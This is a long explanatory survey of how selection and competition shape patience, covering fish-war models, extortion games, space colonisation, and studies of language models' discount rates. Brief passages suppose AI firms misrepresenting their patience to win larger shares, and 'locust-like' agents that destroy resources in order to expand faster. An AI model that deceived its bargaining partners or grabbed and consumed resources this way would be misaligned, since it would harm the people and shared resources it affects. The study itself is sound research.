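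The 2% figure is open to question. Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, noted that mothers have children at different ages. A woman who gives birth at 20 would need her savings to double in 20 years, which takes 3.5% a year, while one who gives birth at 30 would need them to double in 30 years, which takes 2.3%. At an interest rate of 3%, the first should save nothing for this purpose and the second should save more than she does, so no single rate suits both. They also objected that Rogers ignored mortality and valued all children equally, even though a child who inherits more is more likely to survive. They concluded that the theory makes no firm prediction about interest rates.

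Sexual reproduction may even make people *more* patient. In the main model of Robson and colleagues' 2012 paper, parents divide resources between their own survival and their newborns'. Because each child is only half related to them, parents devote more to their own survival. Adults then die less often, which lowers their discount rate. This half-relatedness has no direct effect on impatience, since it applies equally to present and future children.

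How patient selection makes people may also depend on whether it acts on individuals or groups. In Robson and Szentes (2014), *A biological theory of social discounting*, private saving evolves through competition between individuals and public saving through competition between groups. As a result, private capital must return at least 2 to 3% more than public capital, so people shaped this way would be more patient when deciding together than alone.

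Robson and Samuelson explain the high measured rates differently, by risk that strikes everyone at once, such as drought or an epidemic. Suppose types A and B multiply freely for ten years, and then a disaster kills all but one in 1,024 of each. A's numbers don't grow over the whole cycle, but A gains on B by a factor of 4.2, and delaying reproduction by a year halves its value throughout. So humans could have evolved to discount heavily even though their numbers barely grew over the long run. I would expect the same of AI agents if investment booms and busts created and shut down copies in waves.

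### Exact copies

Rogers's halving arises because a child mixes the genes of two parents. A copy of a program inherits everything. In his formula, the yearly discount rate is

ln(1/s)/T + population growth

where s is the share of the parent's genes that the child inherits and T is the length of a generation in years. For an exact copy, s = 1 and the first term is zero, so only population growth remains. Chu, Chien and Lee (2008), in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, reach the same result for a species with one sex.

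In *Evolved Preferences* (1997), Hanson compared the factor of two per generation with the "maximal patience" that Blume and Easley's work on markets implies for investors, who pass on their wealth without mixing it with anyone else's. He expected the longer time horizon to win as people found ways other than sex to pass on information. When a reader asked whether this meant cloning oneself or designing one's offspring, he replied that the analysis was probably the same for both.

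How much patience copying favours depends on how likely the offspring are to keep the trait. In the follow-up *Re: Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) considers a meme, an idea that spreads from person to person. If a future host has only a 10% chance of holding the meme, selection on it should favour even more impatience than selection on a gene, which has a 50% chance of reaching each child.

AI firms could fall anywhere on this scale. A firm that runs identical copies of one system has s = 1. If a firm instead replaces its system every year with a newly trained one that has an 80% chance of keeping the old one's goals, Rogers's formula, taken at face value, adds 22 percentage points to the annual discount rate. That is about nine times what sexual reproduction adds in humans. The effect is larger, despite the more faithful inheritance, because the generations are much shorter.

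### Maximal patience and the growth rate

These results seem to conflict. Selection among investors favours the lowest δ, other things equal, but selection among copies favours discounting at the growth rate, which may be very high.

They describe discounting of different things. An AI agent that cares only about its share of all the copies running in the year 2100 does not mind waiting, so its δ is zero. But if it is offered two copies after one year or three after two years, in open space, it will take the two, because they will have more descendants in 2100. It therefore discounts *copies* at the growth rate.

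The same goes for wealth. By the Ramsey rule, even a perfectly patient investor with θ = 1 demands a return equal to its own growth rate.

In a follow-up message, Hanson wrote that self-replicating machines would be a better comparison for the patient beings of the far future than the calm, ancient aliens of science fiction that readers had pictured. His reason was that those aliens don't grow at the rate the models predict, which is "as fast as possible".

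This weakens the hopeful argument considerably for as long as growth lasts. An agent whose copies multiply by 1.3 a year gives a resource that arrives in ten years only 7% of the weight of the same resource today, however patient it is. During growth, it could be hard to tell apart from an agent with a high δ. Once growth stops, the first agent will wait as long as necessary for a larger total if established copies are safe, whereas the agent with a high δ will still prefer to get resources sooner.

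### Patient families and the fall in interest rates

The most ambitious attempt to measure selection for patience in humans is *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate* (2023), by Radoslaw Stefanski of the University of St Andrews and Alex Trew of the University of Glasgow. They start from the long decline in real interest rates, which fell worldwide from around 11 or 12% in the fourteenth century to 2 or 3% today. The return on English land fell from about 10% to 1 or 2%. If θ = 1, the Ramsey rule becomes r = δ + g. Economic growth was close to zero until about 1800 and then rose, which should have raised interest rates. Since interest rates fell instead, δ must have fallen.

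A population can become more patient without any individual becoming more patient. In the model, parents pay for children now and get much of the benefit later, so having children is a form of saving. More patient parents have more children, who inherit their parents' patience exactly. Each generation, a family's share of the population is multiplied by a number proportional to its discount factor, β, the weight it gives to welfare one generation (25 years) ahead. If one family has β = 0.22 and another has β = 0.20, the first family's size relative to the second increases by 10% per generation. After 28 generations, that ratio is about 14 times what it was at the start.

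Stefanski and Trew ran the model from 1300 to 2000 with 10,000 types of family. They set it up so that world population grows from 370 million to 6.08 billion and the spread of patience in 2000 matches experiments in Denmark and a global survey. They set the level of patience from long-run returns on shares. In the model, about 90% of people in 1300 belong to families with β below 0.1, which means a δ above 9% a year. By 1900 the median β is about 0.2, or a δ of around 6.5%.

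The interest rate in this model falls by nine percentage points, compared with an average decline of nearly eleven in the data. To isolate the effect of selection, Stefanski and Trew ran a version in which everyone is equally patient, and the rate fell by less than two points. When they added the actual growth in productivity and population, the rate in that version rose by more than two points. Selection accounts for 97 to 116% of the fall between the first and last observations, 59 to 69% of the average decline, and 53 to 69% of the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

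Some outside evidence fits the model. British investment has risen as a share of income since 1300, roughly as the model predicts. English wills from 1585 to 1638 show that richer fathers left more surviving children. In a modern German survey, people who describe themselves as patient have more children, after controlling for age and income. An earlier version of the paper, Stefanski and Trew (2022), also found more births per woman in European countries where people are more patient on average.

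But nobody measured patience in 1300, so Stefanski and Trew estimated its medieval distribution by starting from the modern one and running selection backwards. The impatience of medieval people is therefore an inference from the model, and the main evidence for it is the fall in interest rates. The model fits the size of that fall better than the level of rates. Its basic version implies an interest rate of about 6% in 2000, because Stefanski and Trew matched it to returns on shares.

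Perfect inheritance is another strong assumption. Stefanski and Trew argue that random errors in inheritance would speed selection up, because an unusually patient child can found a fast-growing line, while an unusually impatient child's line soon becomes negligible. But selection would be slower if the children of very patient parents tended to drift back towards the average. They know of no data that would settle how strong this drift is.

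Type B, which waited, lost to type A, but patience wins clearly here because every generation in the model lasts 25 years, so no family can get ahead by having children sooner. Leaving out that advantage probably matters little for humans. World population grew by only about 0.4% a year between 1300 and 2000, so an early birth added barely more to a family's share of later generations than a late one. In a population of AI agents that doubled every year, including the advantage could reverse the result.

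The link between patience and number of offspring may not carry over to AI agents either. Human parents decide whether to have children and bear much of the cost. If a company or its customers decide how many copies of a program to run, a patient program has no obvious way to get more copies than an impatient one. An AI firm that paid for its own copies from its earnings would be closer to the families in the model.

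Even if selection ran to completion, the winners would not be very patient. In the model, β must stay below 0.573, which corresponds to a discount rate δ of about 2.2% a year. A family at that limit gives welfare a century from now about 11% of the weight it gives welfare today. The model's population is still moving towards the limit in the year 6100.

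## Where patience is a disadvantage: shared, contested and unclaimed resources

A patient saver grows rich because whatever it leaves alone today will still belong to it tomorrow. This is true of money in a bank account in a well-run country, but not of a fishing ground that several countries use, a farm with an armed neighbour, or land that belongs to whoever gets there first. In each of these settings, an impatient agent can do better than a patient one.

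### A shared stock

Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, modelled two countries that fish the same waters. Each year, each country chooses how much to catch, and the remaining fish breed to form the next year's stock. Each country's utility is the logarithm of its own catch (θ = 1), and it discounts later years by its own discount factor, β. The countries don't compete to sell fish, so one affects the other only through what it leaves in the sea.

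The model measures the stock as a fraction of its natural maximum. If a fraction S remains after the year's fishing, the next year begins with S^α, where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1/2, a stock that has fallen to a quarter of its maximum recovers to half in one year, while at α = 1 it doesn't regrow.

The case without regrowth is the simplest. A country that owned such a stock alone would use up a fraction 1 − β of what was left each year, which is 1% if β = 0.99 and 10% if β = 0.90. When the two countries share it, each takes that fraction of what the other leaves:

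patient country's share = 0.01 × (1 − impatient country's share)

impatient country's share = 0.10 × (1 − patient country's share)

In the solution, the patient country catches about 0.9% of the stock each year and the impatient one about 9.9%. The impatient country therefore gets eleven fish for every one the patient country gets, and eventually catches eleven twelfths of the stock. After twenty years, only a tenth of the stock is left.

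Now suppose the countries have the same preferences as before but put a fence down the middle, so that each owns half. Each year the patient country uses 1% of what remains in its half, and the impatient country uses 10%. Over all time, each consumes half of the original stock. After twenty years the patient country still has 82% of its half and the impatient one has 12%, so the patient country owns 87% of everything that remains.

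The patient country doesn't fish harder because, in the model, it has to consume its catch in the same year. A bigger catch would mean more to eat now and less later, which it dislikes. If it could freeze the fish, or sell them and invest the money, it would want to catch as many as it could immediately, because its rival couldn't take what it had stored or invested. AI firms could do this with most shared resources, by turning a shared forest or aquifer into machines that they own. Patient firms would then no longer lose out to impatient ones, but they would use up the forest sooner instead of conserving it.

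Regrowth reduces the patient country's disadvantage. With α = 1/2 and the same two discount factors, the impatient country catches only about 20% more than the patient one. But sharing still depletes the stock heavily, and one impatient country fishing alone would leave more fish than two patient countries fishing together. A patient country fishing alone would hold the stock at about 50% of its natural maximum, and an impatient one would hold it at 45%. Two patient countries together would hold it at 33%, and a patient and an impatient country together at 31%.

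More users deplete a shared stock faster. Alderborn and Marín-Solano (2025), in *A Coalitional Great Fish War Model with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, give a formula for how much any number of countries would use. By this formula, a hundred countries with β = 0.99 sharing a stock that doesn't regrow would together use half of what remained each year, although any one of them would use only 1% a year if it owned the stock alone.

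The model is fairly crude, since it assumes that every country has the same fishing costs and uses logarithmic utility, which is a special case. Alderborn and Marín-Solano summarise field studies of fishers, which had mixed results. Among shrimp fishers in Brazil, the more impatient used gear that was more likely to deplete the fishing ground. In Zanzibar, more impatient fishers caught less, possibly because they had invested less in equipment.

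### Agreements to hold back

The countries overfish because each expects the other to respond to the size of the stock. If one country leaves a fish in the water, the stock is larger next year and the other country takes its usual fraction of the larger stock, so the first country gets only part of the benefit. *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) shows that the overfishing disappears if two equally patient countries fix all their future catches at the outset and cannot change them. The rival's catch then stays the same whatever the first country leaves, so the first country keeps the whole benefit of its restraint.

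Amir and Nannerup note that economists generally regard such a commitment as unrealistic, since countries can reopen their plans. AI agents might be able to bind themselves more reliably than people can, which is one of the better reasons to expect patient AI firms to look after a common resource. Those firms would still need to start with a good agreement, and firms that hadn't signed it could fish as they liked.

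Countries that can't commit to smaller catches may be able to sustain them with threats. In Cave's *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (1987), two countries agree to catch less, and if one cheats, both go back to overfishing for good. Patience helps here because the threat deters only a country that cares about future fish. However, Hannesson (1997), in *Fishing as a Supergame*, found that at reasonable discount rates, threats can sustain cooperation among only a fairly small number of agents when the fish move around a lot. Alderborn and Marín-Solano report that in an earlier model, where countries discount at a constant rate and choose their catches simultaneously, no coalition of more than two holds together, however many countries there are.

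Differences in patience also complicate agreements to share a resource. Breton and Keoula (2014), in *A great fish war model with asymmetric players*, studied coalitions of patient and impatient countries. An agreement can still benefit everyone, but the impatient members may need a larger share of the catch, since they lose less if the talks fail. That gives a patient country a reason to pretend to be impatient. Gråd's master's thesis, *Misreporting time preferences in the cooperative management of a common fish pool* (2016), examined when this works. Pretending often benefits the individual country but lowers total welfare, and if both countries pretend, both can end up worse off than if they had been honest. An AI firm that demands a large share today may therefore be a patient firm pretending to be impatient.

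Even an honest coalition may not keep to its own plan. *International fisheries agreements* (2024) argues that a coalition can be inconsistent over time when its members discount the future at different rates. Impatient members care little about what happens in thirty years, so the plan for that year mostly reflects the patient members' wishes and calls for restraint. When that year arrives, the impatient members care about it very much and want to change the plan.

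### Threats against what one owns

Secure boundaries give limited protection against an armed neighbour. Levine, Modica and colleagues (2015) study this problem in *Evolution of Impatience* using the Farmer-Sheriff game. A farmer divides a bushel of wheat between eating and planting. If the farmer meets a sheriff, the sheriff divides their own bushel between eating and buying the means to punish, then demands a tribute. The farmer either pays after the harvest or refuses and is punished one period later.

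The delay protects impatient farmers. Suppose a punished farmer would lose 10 bushels. A farmer with β = 1 will pay up to 10 bushels to avoid the punishment. A farmer with β = 0.5 cares half as much about a loss one period later, so he will pay at most 5. The sheriff can see how patient the farmer is before buying weapons, and buys fewer when there is less to extract. If the harm from weapons rises with the square root of spending on them, the threatened punishment also falls by half, to 5 bushels. The impatient farmer then pays 2.5 bushels, a quarter of what the patient farmer pays.

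Impatient farmers gain less from their crops because they plant less. If harvests also grow with the square root of the seed planted, a farmer with β = 0.5 plants a quarter as much seed as the patient farmer, harvests half as much, and has three quarters of the net gain. Impatience makes up for this loss only if farmers meet sheriffs often enough, so impatient farmers become more common when there are many sheriffs and less common when there are few.

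Levine and colleagues let selection act on the total wheat each type ends up with, undiscounted, so a preference for early consumption is not an advantage in itself. Impatience still persists among farmers. With only two possible types of farmer, the population can settle into a stable mixture of both. When every level of patience is possible, farmers settle at some degree of impatience (β below 1), provided that meeting a sheriff also brings a large enough benefit, such as protection from others.

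Among sheriffs, selection always favours patience, because weapons bought today bring in tribute only later. The population as a whole would be best off with patient farmers, who plant the right amount, and sheriffs so impatient that they never buy weapons. Selection instead pushes farmers towards impatience and sheriffs towards patience. So even where competition favours patient agents, they may be the ones that live by extortion.

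The result holds only if sheriffs can tell how patient a farmer is. If they treated every farmer alike, an impatient farmer would pay as much as a patient one and harvest less. Levine and colleagues suggest that a sheriff could also learn about farmers by watching how their parents behaved. The patience of an AI system that runs in many copies would probably be easier to judge than a farmer's, since anyone can observe how the other copies respond to threats. But impatience helps the farmer only by making a refusal to pay credible. An AI firm that could commit itself to never paying would get the same protection while remaining patient.

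Patience is an advantage in other kinds of bargaining. In Ariel Rubinstein's standard model of two people dividing a prize, the more patient person gets the larger share because they lose less by waiting for a better offer. Patience weakens an agent when what comes later is a punishment rather than a reward.

Property can also be insecure without anyone making a demand. As with expropriation, a yearly chance p of losing an asset works roughly like an extra p on δ. The chance of still having the asset after t years is (1 − p)^t, so the weight the owner gives to a benefit from it at that time is

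[β × (1 − p)]^t

An owner with β = 0.99 and a 5% yearly risk of seizure discounts by a factor of about 0.94 a year, as if its δ were roughly 6%. A perfectly patient owner facing the same risk gives a benefit fifty years away only 8% of the weight of a benefit today, because it doesn't expect to still own the asset then.

A risk that falls mainly on natural assets is worse for nature than one that falls equally on everything an owner has. Suppose a forest gains 4% in value each year, and the money from felling it could earn a safe 3% elsewhere. A secure owner interested only in returns keeps the forest. If there is a 2% yearly risk that somebody seizes it, its expected return drops to about 1.9%, and the owner fells the forest. This comparison doesn't involve δ, so a perfectly patient owner would make the same choice.

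The danger of theft may help explain why few human groups have saved for the very long run. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson suggests that cultures learned not to rely on stored wealth, which people could steal or squander. They instead spent their effort on converts, children, prestige and war, where the gains are harder to take away. He offers this as one of three possible explanations and prefers a mixture, in which cultures are still learning to make long plans.

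### Resources that nobody owns yet

Suppose two firms discover a young forest with no owner. It is worth 100 now and will be worth 160 when it matures. If both wait, they can split it and get 80 each. If one cuts it down now while the other waits, that firm gets 100 and the other gets nothing. If both cut it down now, they get 50 each and lose the extra growth. Each firm therefore does better by cutting at once, whatever the other does, even if it doesn't discount the future at all (δ = 0).

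*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) applies this logic to space settlement. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star with useful material around it, grow there for a time, and then launch "seeds" towards other oases. Whoever lands first owns the oasis, since Hanson thinks prior claims would be hard to enforce against travellers moving at a good fraction of the speed of light. Colonists differ in what they value, and the process has gone on long enough for selection to determine which of them are at the frontier.

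Suppose that, on average, two of the seeds launched from each frontier oasis succeed in founding colonies. Some colonists could then launch earlier or fly further between stops, giving up a little of that growth for speed, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would move ahead and become the new frontier. This can continue until no growth is left to give up. At a stable frontier, therefore, only one seed from each oasis survives on average, however many the colonists launch, and the rest of what the oasis could produce has gone into staying in front.

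Hanson finds that, once the expansion has settled into a steady wave, selection at the frontier produces colonists with "infinite patience" about any investment whose returns keep up with the wave, however long those returns take. They discount returns that fall behind it. This is a problem for the fourth premise of the hopeful argument, that a patient agent does not ruin what it will need later. The colonists can ruin an oasis because they won't need it later, when their descendants will be somewhere else.

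Hanson compares the expansion to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists may pass by resources that can't support fast growth because they aren't worth stopping for. A slow-growing natural stock might therefore survive for a while through neglect, but Hanson notes that slower waves of colonists could follow and use what the fast ones left behind.

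Hanson's model assumes that no one coordinates across colonies, that technology has stopped improving, and that there are many generations of colonists. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, discusses the last assumption. Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. If probes can cross very long distances, there are far fewer generations, and internal competition might lead to different strategies.

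In Hanson's model, agents favor speed because they are in a race. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, considers agents that value speed from the start. He calls them "locust-like", a term he later regrets. Most agents want resources in order to do something with them, but locusts only want to grow and consume as fast as possible. Suppose burning up a galaxy would let an agent reach the next one 1% faster. A locust would burn it, and might reach the next galaxy before an agent that hesitated because it wanted to use the first one.

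A locust could plan over billions of years and care as much about the last galaxy as the first, so it need not have a high δ. Its advantage is that it never has to save anything for later. This lets it outcompete thrifty agents, and patient agents usually need to be thrifty. An agent that wants resources for later can try to copy the locust until the race is over, but if winning requires destroying those resources, it loses what it wanted to save.

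### Whether the race can be stopped

When every competitor loses from a race, they all have a reason to agree to slow down. Carlsmith is optimistic about such agreements and thinks better technology may make them easier. Hanson (2008) expects our descendants to strip their surroundings or live sustainably depending on how strongly they coordinate. The two firms in the forest could sign a contract to wait, and a court or trusted software could enforce it.

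This reply doesn't work on locusts, which gain nothing by slowing down because they value the race itself. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require constraining them, for instance by banning their creation or stopping them from growing powerful. He finds this alarming too, since it could require so much central control that it becomes oppressive or stops anything new from happening.

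It is an open question how likely such agents are. Carlsmith concedes that he is cheating a little by choosing the values that cause the most trouble, and that actual competition might never produce them. But he also sees gradual pressure toward them, because an agent that comes to value growth slightly for its own sake may gain a slight advantage, and so may one that values it slightly more. This could plausibly start with AI firms whose builders reward them for expansion.

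Another reply is that haste gains little if defence is easier than attack. An agent that reached a resource first could then protect it easily, and a rival that wasted fuel on speed would gain an advantage only in claiming what was left. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks this is about 80% likely to be right, and estimates that leaving locusts unchecked would lose roughly 20% of the value of the future. Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident about how wars in space would go.

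One argument for the defenders comes from a discussion of war in space published by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. A laser beam can't change course after it is fired. Someone in the Andromeda galaxy who aims at the Milky Way sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Anything that moves deliberately, such as a fleet or a habitat, could be almost anywhere by then.

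According to the same discussion, attackers could still hit stars, because their positions are predictable. Planets, forests and rivers can't evade attack either. Earth also lacks the distances that protect a fleet, and burning a forest is much easier than guarding it. The argument therefore applies much better to a mobile AI firm than to a living planet. Easy defence also makes it more valuable to arrive first, since the winner can keep what it takes. It would reduce conflict in a world whose resources all had owners, but it could speed up the scramble for any that didn't.

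The table lists the conditions under which patient or hasty agents tend to gain. The last column is a judgement, because nobody has yet observed an economy run by AI firms.

| Condition | Favours patience | Favours haste | Likely among AI firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | One secure owner | Many users who can't exclude each other | Patience for land, factories and chips while states enforce ownership; haste for air, oceans and much groundwater |
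| Regrowth of a shared stock | Fast | Slow or none | Varies by resource; haste for old forests and ancient groundwater |
| Use of what an agent takes | It can store or invest it | It must consume it at once | Mostly storable, so patient firms keep up but may strip shared stocks early |
| Agreements | Few parties with binding commitments | Many parties, or outsiders who never signed | Uncertain: software may help firms commit, but one outsider can do a lot of damage |
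| Threats | Owners can credibly refuse to pay | Attackers can see who fears later losses | Haste, unless firms can bind themselves to refuse |
| Risk of seizure | Low | High, especially for assets that can't move | Patience under stable governments; haste during a struggle for power |
| New resources | Someone allots them in advance | The first to arrive owns them | Haste, at least early on, in space and in new kinds of asset |
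| Attack and defence | Defence is cheap | Attack is cheap | Unknown in space; on Earth, living systems are hard to defend |

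## How patient AI agents and AI firms are, and what shapes it

Suppose an AI firm can spend 100 today on a project that will pay 300 in twenty years, a return of about 5.6% a year. The language model that runs the firm would accept 2% a year, so it favours the project. But its instructions are to maximise profit over the next five years, the firm's shareholders want at least 8%, and its bank can call in a loan if this year's earnings fall. Any one of these could stop the project, so a firm like this can be no more patient about long investments than the least patient party that can block them.

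An AI firm's patience could therefore come from the model's own preferences, the goal it works towards, the return its owners require, or market rules such as when debts are due. A different process selects each one.

Training shapes an AI model's preferences. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. This works well for coding and maths, where a computer can check the answer, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm. If rewards arrive at the end of each task, they do little to train the model to take account of what happens twenty years later. Any patience it has may be mostly a by-product of the text it was trained on.

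Customers influence AI agents' goals by choosing between products. A pension fund may want a system that looks decades ahead, while a day trader does not. Most work is due within days or weeks, so customers will often choose a system for its speed and reliability and never find out how much weight it gives to the year 2100.

Investors set the required return. If people own the shares, the patient savers who gradually accumulate wealth are people, and the model is more like their employee. The required return also depends on more than patience, because by the Ramsey rule it rises with the growth shareholders expect in their own consumption.

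The market also removes firms that can't pay their bills, however good their long-term plans are. This favours firms with large reserves and low costs, which a firm may have because it is patient or cautious, or because a regulator requires them.

The first step of the hopeful argument therefore applies most directly to an AI firm that has no outside owners and reinvests its earnings towards a goal nobody can change. The δ of the model or its goal would then determine how much the firm saves. Ordinary shareholders could take out the profits every year even if the model were perfectly patient.

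### METR's time horizon

AI systems can work alone on much longer tasks than they could a year ago, which may look like growing patience. The best-known measure of this comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on many tasks, mostly in software, and defines a model's time horizon as the human working time of tasks the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. The time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would pass 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in under two years.

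These hours measure a task's difficulty, not the model's δ. A model may work much faster than a person, so a 27-hour task may not require it to wait long, and nobody offers it a smaller reward for stopping early.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for more uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for models than 2-minute ones. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30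 minutes to 5 hours.

Time horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR (2026) puts them 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that require viewing a screen and operating a computer, and estimates Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the test tasks as "cleaner" than real paid work, and AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

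Looking after a forest or a fortune for decades takes judgement, because the results come slowly and are hard to interpret. Models still seem weak at this sort of judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. So for a while, AI firms could be much better at finishing large projects than at foreseeing results decades ahead, whatever their δ.

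### Money now or money later

*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of what language models prefer, tested their patience by having them choose between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 in 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. These estimates show how fast money loses value for the model as the delay gets longer.

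For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the resulting curve was hyperbolic, as it often is for people. A hyperbolic discounter values a dollar in t years at 1/(1 + kt) dollars, where k measures impatience, so its yearly discount rate falls as the delay grows. With k = 0.5, a dollar due in one year is worth 67 cents now, and a dollar due in ten years is worth 17 cents. An agent that discounted by a third every year would value the ten-year dollar at less than 2 cents. Hyperbolic curves fitted larger models better, which *Utility Engineering* takes as a sign that these models give considerable weight to the future.

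But hyperbolic discounters also change their minds. With k = 0.5, an owner would rather fell a forest for 130 in eleven years than for 100 in ten. Ten years later, the owner values 130 in another year at only 87, and so fells the forest at once for 100. The main analysis also excluded models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve, so the result doesn't show that language models in general have stable discount rates.

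Models look patient next to people. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and found the models near the patient end. Some of their answers implied discount factors above 1, meaning they would prefer to receive the same money later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude, Gemini and two small Qwen models a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The models' discount rates (k) ranged from 0.0016 to 0.0025 a day, compared with 0.013 for a human comparison group.

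At those rates, the AI models would value $100 in six months at $69 to $78 today, and the people at $30. The AI models are still much less patient than the winners in growth models. An owner with δ = 1% would value the same $100 at more than $99.

Even these figures may be poor measures of δ. Anyone who can earn 5% in a bank should take $1,000 now over $1,040 in a year, however patient they are, because they could turn the $1,000 into $1,050. A language model answering a questionnaire has no bank account and nothing to buy, so its answers may just reflect what people write about money.

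### How stable the answers are

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also varied the later sum to find where a model switched between waiting and taking the money now. For the smaller Qwen model, this gave a median k of 0.018, about seven times the questionnaire's estimate and higher than the human figure. This model chose less sensibly when it reasoned step by step. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, explaining that it might need the money immediately. When it played a heroin user, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait for $925, with almost the same explanation both times. A larger Qwen model in the same role chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today.

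In a second test, 30 models each answered 960 prompts offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. The order of the options often changed the answer. When the prompt gave no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later sum 94% of the time if it was listed second but only 17% of the time if it was listed first. Order affected some stronger models less. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later sum 96% of the time when it was listed second and 92% when it was listed first, and GPT-5.4 did so 92% and 83% of the time.

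However, consistently preferring the later sum is weak evidence of great patience. Turning $20,000 into $100,000 over nine and a half years takes a return of 18.5% a year, so agents with discount rates of 1% and 15% would both wait.

Some prompts added a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month payment could meet. Several of the strongest models chose that payment at least 95% of the time, while one small Qwen model mostly picked whichever option was listed first. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found similarly disordered choices in most of its models, whose chance of choosing the later sum didn't both rise steadily with the premium and fall steadily with the delay.

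People may also be able to set a model's patience. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, both reasoning models, changed their choices by nearly as much as the test allowed. GPT-4o and some others became less patient when told to be future-oriented. The two reasoning models were also more patient when playing a finance minister and less patient in an imagined disaster.

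Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to a small model's internal activity, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. If patience is this easy to change, an AI firm's δ may be more like a setting than a trait, and competition would select among the people or systems that control the setting.

### From answers to actions

A model may say it would wait and then not wait. *Utility Engineering* compared models' stated preferences with their answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models picked the option they had rated highest a little over 60% of the time. Stated preferences therefore predict free choices, but not very reliably, and these questions didn't involve waiting.

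Advice on saving is closer to action, because people may follow it. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated people who followed an AI model's advice every year of their adult lives, and estimated the preferences that would lead someone to save and invest that way. Their estimates use one number for both attitude to risk and θ. The last column of the table applies the earlier growth formula, (r − δ)/θ, with a safe return of 5%.

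| Source of the advice | β | δ | θ | Yearly wealth growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, people's own requests | 1.034 | −3.3% | 5.3 | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2, a structured request by the researchers | 0.990 | 1.0% | 4.7 | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, people's own requests | 1.054 | −5.1% | 5.1 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, people's own requests | 1.032 | −3.1% | 5.3 | 1.5% |

A negative δ gives later welfare more weight than present welfare, but the high θ cancels most of the advantage. The less patient owner from the earlier comparison (δ = 3%, θ = 1) would grow its wealth at least as fast as any of the four, and its lead would widen if returns rose.

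The estimates probably don't describe real preferences, though. Almost a third of the saving rates that GPT-5.2 recommended were multiples of 10%, and 98% of its recommended withdrawals in retirement were at or below the common rule of thumb of 4% of savings. It advised people who had lost their jobs to cut their spending by about half, even when they had plenty saved. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the model may recommend high saving rates because people tend to save less than they are told to. If so, the rates would reflect caution on a client's behalf rather than patience.

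Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, tested whether a language model would wait by adapting the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for a larger reward. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose whether to eat or keep waiting at every simulated minute for twenty minutes, with one point for eating and two for waiting to the end. It waited to the end in 76% of 19,200 runs, and about half of the failures came at the first opportunity.

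The role the model played had the largest effect. At any given minute, the odds of giving in were 66 times as high for a model playing a child as for one playing an adult. Agents that could see what others chose gave in more often than agents on their own. When the prompts mentioned neither age nor a craving for sweets, almost every run lasted to the end. Because the minutes passed only in the text and the model lost nothing by waiting, the experiment tested how well a model stays in character more than how much it values the future.

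### Simulated commons

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a lake of fish, a pasture or a river that their factories pollute. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to take and then discuss it. If they take too much, the resource collapses. All but the strongest models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. Most failed because they couldn't work out how their choices would affect the group over time.

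The agents did considerably better when they were given a hint about what would happen to the resource if everyone took as much as they were about to take. The hint combines a forecast with the moral idea that nobody should take more than everybody could, so it's unclear whether thinking about the future or about fairness made the difference. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that large models could sustain the resource with or without the hint, while smaller models failed without it.

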